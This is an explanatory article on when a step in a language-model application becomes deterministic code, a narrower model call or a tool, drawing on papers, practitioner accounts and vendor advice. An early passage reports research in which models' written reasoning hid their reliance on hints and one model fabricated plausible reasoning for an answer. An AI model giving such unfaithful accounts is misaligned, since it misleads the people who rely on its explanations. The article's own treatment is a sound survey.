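# Choosing whether a reasoning step becomes deterministic code, a narrower model call or a tool

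## What can replace one opaque model call?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Many applications built on language models begin as a single request that contains all the instructions and material, and the model returns a finished answer. This design is quick to build but hard to repair, because when the answer is wrong, the developer has the input and output but little reliable evidence of what happened between them.

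The usual alternative to one opaque model call is to break the task into steps, each with its own input and output, and decide what should carry out each one. A step can become ordinary code, a narrower language model call, or a call to an outside program such as a database. The choice affects how often the system makes mistakes, whether anyone can trace them afterwards, and how much each run costs.

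### Inside a model call

A model call is one request to a language model together with its reply. The model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model predicts a distribution over possible next tokens, draws one, appends it to the input and repeats. The whole input is called the context, and the part with the user's instructions is called the prompt. The model's parameters stay fixed during use, so nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program puts the earlier material back into the context.

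Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic for one token. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum over all j of exp(z_j / T)
```

T is the temperature, which the developer can usually set. In their toy example, a customer-support system has four possible next moves: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the same customer message can lead to a lookup in one run and an escalation in another. At T = 0.5 the probability of a lookup rises to 87%.

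None of this arithmetic produces a list of reasons. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, a chain of thought, before they answer, but experiments give good reason not to assume that this text explains the answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises 2023 tests in which Turpin and colleagues put biasing cues into prompts, such as a suggested wrong answer or a reordering of multiple-choice options. The cues changed the answers without any matching change in the stated reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time, though that rate may not apply to newer models. Anthropic's circuit-level study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found cases in which the model fabricated a plausible chain of reasoning to support a given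 answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes that the fabrication could be seen in the researchers' map of the internal computation but not in the text.

The written reasoning sometimes contributes to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that it tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, and another finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Developers have trouble telling these cases apart. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) looks for the difference in the model's internal states, which a developer who rents a model from a provider usually cannot read.

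### Programs, traces and an invented expense claim

A language model program combines ordinary code with one or more calls to a language model. If code sets the order of the steps, the program is a fixed workflow. If the model chooses the next step after receiving the previous result, it is an agent loop. Either kind can keep a trace, which records each step's inputs and outputs and the model and tool calls made during a run. Hydari and Iqbal want the trace to include retries, validation results and the context that the program actually assembled, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs diverged.

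In an invented example, an employee claims for a dinner in Zurich, attaches a photograph of the receipt and writes "dinner with client". The receipt shows 180 Swiss francs for three people. The company reimburses in euros and caps dinners at 60 euros per person. One large model call would receive the photograph, the note and the expenses policy, and return "approve" or "reject".

If the model approves the expense, it may have misread the receipt, skipped the currency conversion (which would put the dinner at exactly 60 a head), or treated the cap as a guideline. A chain of thought might correctly identify the error, but the developer could not rely on it to do so.

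Split up, the claim has four steps:

- A model call reads the receipt and returns the date, amount, currency and number of diners.
- A request to an exchange-rate service fetches the rate for that day, say 1.05 euros to the franc.
- Code converts the total to 189 euros, divides by three and compares 63 with the cap.
- A second model call, or a person, judges whether the dinner had a business purpose.

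The trace now contains the 180, the 1.05 and the 63. Unlike the steps in a chain of thought, these numbers are certain to be the ones used, because the code that applied the cap received no others. If the amount is wrong, the error is in the first step, but the trace doesn't show why the first call misread the receipt. Splitting a task leaves less of it opaque and shows which parts still are, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the remaining model calls.

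### The options, by three questions

Three questions separate the options: what computes the answer, what information it receives, and whether the answer depends on data from outside the program.

| Option | What computes the answer | What it receives | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic code | Rules fixed before the run | Its arguments | None |
| Narrower model call | A language model doing one defined step | Only the input for that step | None beyond the model itself |
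| Tool | An existing outside program or service | A request in a defined format | Often: live or private records |
| The original call, left alone | A language model doing the whole task | Everything | None, unless the developer adds some to the context |

Deterministic code gives the same output for the same input and calls no model. A narrower model call returns a fixed type of output, such as a number or one of three labels, so the rest of the program can use it without interpreting prose. Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, call this a pseudo-tool because the rest of the program calls it as if it were a tool. They note that in ordinary generation every token depends on all the tokens before it. A tool receives only part of the context, and so does a pseudo-tool.

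In the expense claim, the restriction keeps the words "dinner with client" and the claimant's name out of the call that reads the receipt, so neither can affect the amount it reports. Stray cues easily shifted answers in the experiments on chains of thought, so leaving a cue out of the context is a more reliable safeguard than telling the model to ignore it.

The categories overlap, especially tools and code, since a tool is usually code that someone else maintains or that holds data the program lacks. The exchange rate could come from a table inside the program. The step would then be deterministic code, but the table would be out of date the next morning. A calculator or a solver holds no private data and may be perfectly repeatable, but it counts as a tool because an outside party wrote it and the program reaches it through a defined request. Some tools also contain models. A program calls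 a commercial receipt-reading service like any other tool, but the service makes the kinds of errors a model makes, and the customer may not learn when the vendor replaces the model.

Leaving the original call alone belongs in the table because splitting it can introduce errors. Information that a later step needs may be lost between steps, and if a model misreads an amount, correct arithmetic will still give a wrong result. Kumar and colleagues found that their hand-built workflows did better on average than a single call, but on one set of questions about a small table, the single call got 93% right and the workflow 63%.

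### Separating what a step does from how it is done

Kumar and colleagues also offer a way to postpone the choice, or to change it later. Their framework separates a step's interface from its implementation. The interface is a function stub: a name, a list of inputs with their types, an output type, and a description in ordinary language. For the last step of the expense claim, it might look like this in Python:

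```python
def judge_purpose(
    note: str, attendees: list[str]
) -> Literal["business", "private", "unclear"]:
    """Decide whether the expense had a business purpose,
    using the claimant's note and the list of attendees.
    Return "unclear" if these do not settle it."""
```

The stub doesn't specify how to reach the answer. The developer supplies the method by binding the interface to an implementation, which can be an ordinary Python function. It can also be a single model call, with a prompt that the framework derives from the description or that the developer writes by hand. The developer can also bind the stub to an agent loop with a list of tools, or to a model call that writes Python code for the particular input, in which case the framework runs that code in an isolated environment.

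Code that a model writes afresh for each input is not deterministic code in the sense used here, though it is easy to classify it that way because code computes the answer. Even if that code would run the same way twice, the model may write it differently next time.

The whole task has an interface too, which Kumar and colleagues call the root. If the developer binds the root to a Python function that calls the steps in order, the result is a fixed workflow. If the developer binds it to an agent loop, the model chooses the order of the same steps. Binding it to a single model call restores the original system.

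Each binding is independent, so the developer can replace one step, run the old and new versions on the same claims, and go back if the new one is worse. The framework can save and restore a complete set of bindings. A replacement doesn't have to handle every case. When Kumar and colleagues have a model write Python to take over a step, they let the function abstain by returning nothing or raising an error, and the workflow then falls back on the original model call. If the function returns a wrong answer instead of abstaining (an error of commission), the workflow has no signal that it should fall back.

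This reversibility has limits. Types constrain the form of an answer but don't ensure that it is correct, so a function that returned "business" for every claim would satisfy the stub above. Kumar and colleagues point out that some workflows may tolerate errors in their tools better than others, so a developer has to test a replacement both alone and inside the program. Reverting the program also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as paying a claim.

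### Deterministic is not the same as correct

Repeatability is a common reason for moving a step into code, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result. Suppose a German receipt shows 45,00 euros, and the function that parses amounts assumes the English convention, in which a comma separates thousands. The function drops the comma and returns 4,500 on every run and every machine. The mistake is easy to reproduce and fix, but every German receipt fails in the same way until somebody notices. A model call might read the same receipt correctly on nearly every run and differ only in how it phrases the result. Hydari and Iqbal note that always taking a model's most probable token gives repeatable output under fixed conditions, but the text can become repetitive, and repeatability doesn't measure its quality.

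Developers set the temperature to 0 to make the model always take the most probable token. (The formula would divide by zero, so software treats this setting as a special case.) Although this removes the random draw, identical requests can still produce different replies on most commercial services because of rounding.

Computers store such numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Horace He argues in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that replies vary mainly because of changes in batch size. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the numerical routines add numbers in a different order for different batch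 sizes. This shifts the last digits of the scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different context. A common explanation is instead that parallel processors finish their sums in an unpredictable order, but he writes that a typical server computes exactly the same result when given exactly the same set of requests.

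He tested this by sending one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. The replies came in 80 versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When he used routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical throughout. These routines were slower. In a separate trial with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on the standard software took 42 on the faster of two repeatable versions.

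Queens is in New York City, so that first split changed only the wording, but other splits matter more. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account of the cause and cites studies that found variation at temperature 0 in generated code and in the answers that programs extract from replies. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of two database queries that differ by a few tokens but return different sets of customers. One selects customers whose status is "active", and the other selects those whose status is "active" or "pending". In the expense claim, rewording doesn't affect a step that returns one of three labels, but a near tie between labels could change the result from run to run. The claims with near ties are presumably the borderline ones, which an employee is most likely to dispute and resubmit.

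Fixing the order of addition removes only this one source of variation. A provider can still update the model, and an exchange-rate service will return a new rate tomorrow. Even so, a developer who controls the server can get repeatable replies from a model without rewriting the step as code. Code has the further advantage that, if the rule is short enough to read, a person can work out what it will return for a future claim.

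## Which criteria do practitioners say they use?

Developers who run systems built on language models mostly say they base the choice on reliability and control. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Their main survey results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They use "agent" to cover fixed workflows as well as agent loops.

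Of the 20 teams, 16 use fixed workflows. One team's system automates insurance approvals by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifying risks. The model decides how to carry out each step but can't change their order. Only one team lets the model explore freely, and it does so in an isolated environment where automated tests check the results before anything reaches production. The teams said a fixed order makes the system easier to control and lets human experts oversee it.

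The survey results are consistent with this. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many actions their system takes before a person has to step in, 68% said fewer than ten and 47% said fewer than five. (The paper's abstract gives the first threshold as "at most 10".) Interviewed teams attributed their limits to complex problems, the model's unpredictable plans, and delay.

These figures mainly show what controls the order and length of a run, not what carries out each step. In the insurance workflow, for example, code sets the order of the steps and a model does the reviewing. A team that had replaced all its model calls with code would be unlikely to have answered a survey about agents, so the study can't show how often that happens. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through agent conferences and their own networks, and they describe the results as qualitative evidence, not estimates of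 prevalence. Half of the interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3 as their models, so some of the limits may reflect weaknesses that are less severe in newer models.

Speed and cost mattered less than one might expect. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept a wait of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams called the cost of running the model negligible next to the expert labour it saved. Two teams building voice systems did need fast responses, because callers notice a pause. Another team cut response times by orders of magnitude by storing the tool calls that each common type of request needs. When a similar request arrives, the program looks up those calls instead of asking a model to work them out.

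Outputs can be hard to check. Among 31 respondents, 74% relied on people to check outputs, 52% used a model as a judge and 42% used rules (respondents could choose several). Teams that generate code can compile it and run tests, but one insurance team learns of a mistake only later, through a financial loss or a delayed approval.

### Accounts from people who run the systems

In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes how his company came to move whole workflows into code. The company, Imprint, runs co-branded credit card programmes, according to his introduction to the series, *Building internal agents*. His colleagues post pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) in a Slack channel for review, and they often forgot to mark the finished ones. Larson wrote a prompt telling a model to read the last ten messages, find any link to a pull request, check its status on GitHub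 and add a "merged" emoji where appropriate.

This mostly worked, but the model sometimes marked requests that nobody had merged, and then nobody looked at them, though they still needed a reviewer. Even occasional mistakes of this kind made the marks useless, whereas a missing mark had led to little more than a wasted click.

Imprint then changed its software so that either a model or a Python script can coordinate a workflow. The script can use the same tools and data as the model, and it can still call a model for a particular step. Larson's team starts every workflow with the model in charge and rewrites it as a script if the model proves too unreliable or too slow. He reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can almost always do the rewrite in one attempt. He gives no error counts, so it is unclear how unreliable a workflow has to be before his team converts it. (Microsoft's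 promotion thresholds and the decision rule in the paper *Compiled AI* are attempts to make that kind of judgement explicit.)

*When the LLM Gets Called (And When It Doesn’t)* describes an election-data pipeline that never calls a model where deterministic code gives correct results. One of the pipeline's tasks is to decide whether two names in American election records belong to the same candidate. Exact matching handles 70% of this work, and another rule discards pairs with very different surnames. For the remaining pairs, the program computes a similarity score from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. It accepts pairs that score 0.95 or more. If both candidates are from the same state, it sends pairs that score between 0.35 and 0.95 to a model. The prototype made 30 model calls for about 850 comparisons,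 or 3.5%.

They kept a model because of pairs in the middle range. "Charlie Crist" and "CRIST, CHARLES JOSEPH" are the same man but score 0.451, while "Robert Williams" and "Robert Williams Jr" are different people but score 0.862. The model got both pairs right, which no single cut-off can do because the true match scores lower than the false one.

The project's developers say cost played no part in their rule. They wanted accuracy and reproducibility, because journalists and researchers cite the numbers. They also enforce the rule in the code by giving the layer that parses the files no connection to a model provider, so nobody can add a model call there by accident.

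The developers measured their call counts, but their evidence for the model's accuracy is only 12 pairs of names and nine obscure office titles, all of which it got right. Their own code made mistakes. When a model audited 50 groups of records, it flagged 43 as suspicious, which the developers traced to a bug in how they aggregated the data. It also flagged four groups in which the pipeline had mistaken the ballot-measure choices "For" and "Against" for people.

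In *Deterministic vs. LLM*, the developers of comma, a set of commands for analysing and editing text, also say they use code for any new command that code can handle. They use it for word counts and searches for repeated phrases, but chose not to offer rule-based sentiment analysis because counting happy and sad words fails too often on negation and sarcasm.

They also use code to decide when a loop should stop, a use absent from the other accounts. One comma command revises a draft repeatedly until its critics are satisfied. In the developers' experience, a model that looks for problems always finds some, so the loop would never end if it relied on model critics alone. With a readability score computed from sentence and word length, the loop can stop once the score is within its target range.

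Animesh Goyal, a data scientist at Apple, is more concerned with inputs that change. He worked on a system that classified transcripts of support calls, and he estimates that rules would have needed hundreds of entries to come close to the model's accuracy, plus updates whenever a new product launched. His team edited a prompt instead. He gives no accuracy figures, and Redgate, which sells database software, published his article, *When, and when not, to use LLMs in your data pipeline*. He still prefers code wherever a transformation has one correct answer. Teams often tell him they need a model for the edge cases, and he thinks most of them haven't defined those cases yet.

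### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Both companies sell model calls, so they benefit when developers make more of them, but some of their advice would lead developers to make fewer. In *Building effective agents* (2024), Anthropic recommends the simplest solution possible and says that one well-prepared model call is usually enough for many applications. It recommends fixed workflows for well-defined tasks and agent loops for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, but warns that loops cost more and let errors compound. Anthropic bases this advice on work with dozens of customer teams, but it doesn't publish a comparison of the designs.

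Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* sets out a finer scale. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when it needs them. Anthropic tells authors to match the model's freedom to how fragile the task is and how much it varies:

- For a code review, the skill gives general directions, because several approaches are valid and the best one depends on context.
- For a standard report, it supplies a template that the model may adapt.
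- For a database migration, it gives one exact command and forbids the model to change it.

Even the migration relies on the model following the instruction. The election project has a stronger safeguard because its parser cannot call a model.

*Agent Skill best practices*, in the documentation for Google's command-line agent Gemini CLI, has the same rule about fragility in nearly the same words. One company probably adapted it from the other, so this hardly counts as independent agreement.

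Anthropic advises skill authors to prefer ready-made scripts for deterministic operations over having the model write new code. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* notes, for example, that having a model generate a sorted list token by token is far more expensive than running a sorting algorithm.

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three signs that a task needs a model: decisions that depend on exceptions and context, rule sets that have become too unwieldy to maintain, and heavy reliance on documents or conversation. OpenAI says a deterministic solution may be enough for tasks that show none of these signs. For tasks that do, it suggests building a prototype with the most capable model at every step, then trying smaller ones. This gives developers a baseline, but it also starts them on the most expensive calls. The guide is partly a sales document,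 since it presents OpenAI's own Agents SDK as more flexible than competing frameworks.

To account for error tolerance, OpenAI tells developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change data, whether its actions are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The program can then pause for a check before calling a high-risk tool.

### The criteria side by side

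Tian Pan makes the bluntest case for code in a 2026 blog post, *When Code Beats the Model*. Pan advises developers to skip the model if the possible outputs form a known set, the results must be exact, the inputs follow known patterns, and a model call would be too slow or expensive at the expected volume. The post offers no data of its own, but it and the other accounts together cover the main criteria that practitioners cite.

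| Criterion | Favours code | Favours a model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Someone can state the rule, as with a fixed file format | The answer depends on meaning or context | Broad agreement, from experience; call counts from the election project |
| Error tolerance | One wrong result does lasting harm or defeats the purpose | Several different answers would be acceptable | Larson's experience; advice from Anthropic |
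| Ease of checking | A rule that can check the answer might also produce it | Tests catch errors and let the model try again | Conflicting advice from Tian Pan and Anthropic |
| Volume and cost | Millions of calls | Few calls, or calls that save expert labour | Estimates by Goyal and Tian Pan; interviews by Pan and colleagues |
| Speed | The reply must arrive in under a tenth of a second | Users can wait for minutes | Advice from Goyal; survey by Pan and colleagues |
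| Changing inputs | Formats and categories stay the same | New products or phrasing would force constant rule changes | Goyal's experience; advice from OpenAI |
| Need for audit | Outsiders must be able to reproduce or explain the result | A person reviews the output before it counts | The election project's practice; advice from Goyal |

The accounts agree most about steps with a clear rule. Nobody argues for using a model to do arithmetic or parse a fixed format. For steps that mix clear and unclear cases, Goyal, Tian Pan and the election developers recommend much the same arrangement, where a cheap method handles the clear cases and passes the rest to a model. Goyal's cheap method is a conventional machine-learning classifier, which sends its low-confidence cases to the model.

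### Code first or model first?

Larson starts with a model, while the election developers and comma's developers start with code. When pavel_lishin posted Larson's article to a forum, one commenter asked why the pull-request job had needed a model, since a short script could do all of it. That is a fair criticism of the example, but Larson's general policy is easier to defend, because a prompt works for many of his workflows and he can convert the ones that fail to code with little effort.

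Whether that policy suits another team depends on how much harm errors do before the conversion. A wrong emoji at Imprint delayed a review, but for another team a wrong vote count could be published in a newspaper, and converting the step afterwards would not undo that.

Under either policy, steps the model fails at become code. The policies differ on steps the model does well enough. Larson leaves these to the model, whereas the election developers would still use code if they could, because even a correct model call is slower than code and might return something different next time. None of these teams reports running the same steps both ways and comparing the results. Such comparisons seem to be uncommon. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work.

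Sean Goedecke, who writes about software engineering, objects to fixed workflows for hard tasks because they have to put all the information into the context beforehand, while an agent loop can fetch more as the need arises. He concludes that nobody can build a working coding agent as a fixed workflow. He may be right about coding, but code is unusually easy to test, so agent loops may succeed there as much because of good checks as because the work is hard. The one team in the interviews that allowed free exploration was migrating code and had such checks.

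### Disagreements about cost, checks and audits

The disagreement over cost is mostly about volume. Tian Pan assumes a price of $0.001 to $0.01 per call, which at 100,000 calls a day comes to between $36,500 and $365,000 a year. At the same prices, a company that processes 100 expense claims a day would pay between $36.50 and $365 a year for one model step, less than a developer would charge to replace it. Goyal puts the cost per million rows at $800 to $2,000 for a large model and under $1 for database queries or rules. He presents these as rough figures and gives no source, but the gap is so large that queries or rules would still be cheaper even if the figures were off by a sizeable amount.

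Tian Pan also argues that a developer who writes code to validate a model's output has probably chosen the wrong tool, since similar code could have produced the answer. Anthropic, however, recommends validating a model's output with code. In its example, a model fills in 50 fields of a form from a spreadsheet. The model first writes its planned changes to a file, a script checks them for errors such as fields that don't exist, and the program applies them only after that check.

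Anthropic is generally right here, because checking an answer often takes less knowledge than finding it. Code can confirm that the amount on an expense claim is a positive number in a known currency, but it can't read the amount from a photograph. Tian Pan's point holds when the check contains the whole rule, as with an email address that only needs an "@" sign.

Knowing a step's possible outputs is also not enough to write it as code, because the developer needs a rule that connects each input to the right output. Tian Pan calls a task deterministic by nature if its outputs form a known set, and includes sentiment labels for support tickets among the jobs where deterministic logic almost always wins. But comma's developers decided that they couldn't write acceptable rules for sentiment. Similarly, the business-purpose step in the expense claim has only three labels, but nobody has a rule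 for assigning them. Tian Pan effectively accepts that a known set of outputs isn't enough by recommending a small specialised model, or one with restricted output, for such labels.

The sources disagree more sharply about fraud detection. OpenAI gives it as an example of work suited to an agent, because a model can weigh context and notice suspicious patterns that break no explicit rule. Goyal lists fraud scores among the outputs that should not be built on a model, because regulators want an explanation and the same result each time. The two positions are compatible if the model only flags transactions for a person to examine and auditable code produces the score that goes on record. Many teams may not have faced this choice yet. Of the 29 respondents to the production survey who ranked their challenges, 38% put technical performance first, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% transparency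 and governance. About half of the surveyed systems serve the company's own employees, who are less likely than a regulator to demand an explanation.

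## How do recorded runs show which step to replace?

The criteria that practitioners cite all apply to a single step, but a developer who starts with one large model call has no steps to apply them to. One way to find steps is to search recorded runs for the point where wrong answers begin, reasoning that keeps recurring, or values that a program could have copied without a model call.

### Following a wrong answer back to its source

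Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how to search for failures. They worked at Ought, which developed Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to answer questions about scientific papers. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Split the task into very few steps.
2. Run the program on cases with known answers.
3. Score the results.
4. For each wrong answer, open the trace and find the step that failed.
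5. Change that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its prompt, then run the cases again.

ICE, a viewer built for the fourth stage, records the inputs and outputs of the functions in a Python program and displays the calls as a tree. A developer can list every call to one function side by side and see which parts of a prompt the program filled in.

In Elicit's existing method, a small model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance to the question, and a larger model wrote an answer from the top-ranked paragraph. Reppert and colleagues used this method as their baseline in three case studies. Two of the studies concern clinical trials, in which researchers divide the participants into groups called arms and give each arm a different treatment.

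| Task | Test set | Before | After | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo in a trial | 20 trials | 25% | 65% | Check every paragraph for evidence of a placebo; write the description from several paragraphs |
| Describe how well participants adhered to the treatment | 135 arms | 53% | 70% | Select paragraphs differently; give the answering step worked examples |
| Answer questions about papers on natural language processing (NLP) | 100 questions | 38% | 69% | The same changes as for adherence |

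In the adherence task, the traces showed that most of the baseline's errors began in the selecting step. The baseline got 64 of the 135 arms wrong. In 51 of those cases, it answered that the paper didn't mention adherence when the paper did. Each time, the selecting step had passed on a paragraph that didn't mention adherence, so the answering step was correct about the text it received.

Reppert and colleagues then supplied the right paragraphs themselves, and accuracy rose to 77%. About 31 errors remained, so perfect selection would have removed about 33, far fewer than the 51 traced to selection. Presumably the answering step still failed in some of those cases, even with the right text. The procedure is a loop because the first bad step in a trace can hide a later one.

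To improve selection, they used the larger model to compute, for each paragraph, the probability of the reply that the excerpt doesn't mention the answer. They kept the paragraphs for which this probability was low, which raised accuracy to 61%. Adding worked examples from experts, which showed the answering step how much detail to include, raised it to 70%. Adding a step to prune the selected paragraphs lowered accuracy from 61% to 54%, and so did adding a step to fill in missing context.

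Only 56 of the 135 arms had any information about adherence in the paper, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, more than the baseline.

In the placebo study, the traces also showed that one part of the new program did almost nothing, which the accuracy score alone would not have revealed. The program had two routes for deciding whether a trial used a placebo. The first examined the description of each arm, and the second asked the question about each paragraph separately and combined the answers. Accuracy on this yes-or-no question rose from 71% to 98% across 48 trials, but nearly all of the gain came from the second route. Whenever the first route found a likely placebo arm, it returned "unclear" because of a follow-up question about whether participants could tell which arm they were in.

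The same study included a candidate for deterministic code, a short keyword rule. The rule answered "no placebo" if a paper contained words like "open-label", and "placebo" if it contained none of those but did contain the word "placebo". It got 94% of the yes-or-no questions right, about two fewer trials than the program that used many model calls. When it also had to describe the placebo, by returning the first sentence that mentioned one, it got 10% right. Code could therefore handle the yes-or-no question but not the description, and a developer can find this out only after separating the two.

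The percentages are dated. The main model was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from 2022 that could handle only 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply together, too few for most whole papers. Reppert and colleagues say their decompositions helped mostly by making better use of long texts. Current models can process a whole paper at once, so splitting the task the same way might help much less today. The test sets were also small; the number of correct placebo descriptions rose from 5 to 13.

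The procedure doesn't depend on the model, but it needs known answers, which took work to produce. For the clinical trials, two hired workers each wrote an answer, and someone at Ought decided on the final version, often after substantial changes.

### Turning recurring thoughts into steps

Ought's procedure assumes that the program already has steps, however crude. Kumar and colleagues extract steps from recorded reasoning. Their raw material is either the notes that a model writes between tool calls in an agent loop, or a chain of thought cut into pieces. A language model then sorts this material:

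1. It gives each piece of reasoning a short label that leaves out the details of the case, such as "verify suspect alibi".
2. If there are many labels, it merges the ones that mean the same thing.
3. The program discards rare labels and keeps the most frequent, up to a limit of five in the experiments.
4. For each label that remains, the model writes a typed function stub with a description of the reasoning.

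Each stub becomes a pseudo-tool whose description serves as its prompt. For the expense claims from the first section, the method would probably produce labels such as "convert the currency" and "judge the business purpose". Both steps would start as model calls, because the method doesn't test whether code could do the work. Kumar and colleagues have a separate method for that, in which a model writes code from a step's recorded inputs and outputs.

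The experiment compared the induced pseudo-tools with hand-made toolkits on seven tasks. An agent loop used one toolkit or the other, with the same model (DeepSeek-V3) and test cases.

| Task | Hand-made toolkit | Induced pseudo-tools |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a murderer from alibis and motives | 57.0% | 75.0% |
| Track objects as people move them | 30.2% | 68.9% |
| Assign people to teams | 44.0% | 68.0% |
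| Plan meetings | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| Plan a trip through several cities | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Check basketball teams' plans against league rules | 65.2% | 71.7% |
| Calculate medical scores | 44.0% | 54.0% |

The induced tools did best where the hand-made ones were only reasoning steps, as in the first three tasks. The gain on the basketball rules was three cases out of 46. Kumar and colleagues dismiss the loss on trip planning because both toolkits scored close to zero.

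The paper's main results are less favourable to induced tools. In those results, the loop with hand-made tools gets 16% on trips, which makes the loss on that task look more real. It gets 29% on meetings, which cuts the gain there from 25 points to 6. On medical scores that follow an explicit formula, the hand-made tools get 82% and the induced ones 59%. The case for induction is strongest for pure reasoning, because the large gains on the first three tasks appear in both sets of figures.

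Induction also started with designs that already worked some of the time, and reorganised them. Kumar and colleagues used only recorded runs in which the hand-made agents had reached the right answer.

Creating the tools for the medical task cost about $0.30 and took about ten minutes. Using the tools in an agent loop cost much more. The average in the main results was $11.17 per 100 cases, compared with $1.15 for the hand-made tools, and the basketball task alone cost $68.40. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the loop with learned fixed workflows, the average fell to about $0.70, partly because some of those workflows no longer called a model.

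How often a step occurs is also a weaker guide to whether to replace it than whether it fails. A label is kept because that kind of reasoning recurs, even if it never causes an error. A developer who knows the correct answers can combine the two methods by inducing the steps first and then looking for the ones that fail.

### Tracing each value to its origin

*TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) describes a system of the same name that takes several runs of the same kind of task and produces a workflow that uses code wherever the recorded evidence supports it. The system works from the tool calls in each trace and treats the prose around them as secondary evidence. A language model does the analysis by following written instructions, so repeating it may give a different result. The case studies use traces from AppWorld, a simulator of everyday apps, where an agent loop had attempted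 each kind of task three times.

The analysis first removes noise, such as rereading documentation, retrying failed calls and looking up things the agent never uses. Counting repeated calls doesn't separate noise from useful work, so TraceCompiler compares the calls' arguments. If the arguments change slightly until a call succeeds, the earlier calls were retries, and TraceCompiler keeps only the last one. If each call searches for a different song, all of them are needed. If only a page number goes up, the calls form a loop. Across 56 kinds of AppWorld task, documentation lookups and exact repeats made up a median of 51% of the calls in a task, though some of those repeats may have been sensible checks after a change.

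Next, TraceCompiler works out which calls depend on earlier ones. One call may follow another because it needs the earlier call's result, or just because the agent happened to make them in that order. TraceCompiler accepts a dependency only if the later call uses a value that must have come from one particular earlier call, and not from the user's request, fixed settings, default values or any other earlier call.

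Suppose that in the expense claim, the code divides the bill by 3. If the receipt listed three diners and the claimant's note also included "dinner for three", it would be unclear from the trace whether the 3 came from the receipt or the note. TraceCompiler would mark the dependency as suspected and would not use it to determine the order of the steps.

Finally, it sorts every argument by origin. The expense claim offers an example of each class:

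- A constant is the same in every run and doesn't come from the request, like the cap of 60 euros.
- A user input comes straight from the request, like the claimant's note.
- A copy is the unchanged output of an earlier call, like the receipt date that goes to the exchange-rate service.
- A transform is a value that code can compute from earlier outputs, like the 63 euros per head.
- A residual model decision depends on meaning, like whether the dinner had a business purpose.

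Only the decisions left over after the sorting justify a model call at run time. The sorting is unusually direct evidence about what to replace, because it identifies values that a model had been producing even though they needed no judgement.

### A payment workflow and a playlist without one

One of the two case studies covers requests for money through Venmo, a payment app. In three recorded runs the agent made 34 calls, roughly half of them to look up documentation. One run retried a login, and another paged through a list of friends. The compiled workflow needs 11 calls for the same three runs (three, three and five), provided the user already has an open session.

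TraceCompiler found that the payment request used an access token that only the login call could have produced. It also traced a password to a call nine steps earlier. A method that linked only neighbouring calls would have attributed the password to a page of documentation.

The one decision left to a model was where to look up the recipient. The agent had used the Venmo friend list in two runs and the phone's contacts in the third, and the traces did not show why. El Yadouni and Li did not automate this choice because having code search both address books for a bare first name would be unsafe when money is at stake.

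They then tested the workflow on each run in turn, letting it find the recipient only in ways the other two runs had shown. The benchmark applies seven checks to the state of the simulated apps after each run. Two runs passed all seven. The other passed only one, because its recipient appeared only in the phone's contacts and the other two runs had used the friend list, so the workflow stopped without requesting any money. In total, the workflow passed 15 of 21 checks, but across only three runs.

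Even that result depends on more than the compiled workflow. El Yadouni and Li have no software that can execute TraceCompiler's output, so they translated it into simulator calls by hand. They also wrote rules for this one kind of request to replace the remaining model decision.

In the other case study, an agent updates a Spotify playlist from the songs on a to-do list. The agent made 106 calls over three runs, and TraceCompiler could distinguish the separate song searches from the redundant lookups. But the exported log used one name for showing a playlist, adding a song and removing a song, and omitted the song and playlist identifiers. The traces therefore didn't show whether the agent had added the songs or removed them.

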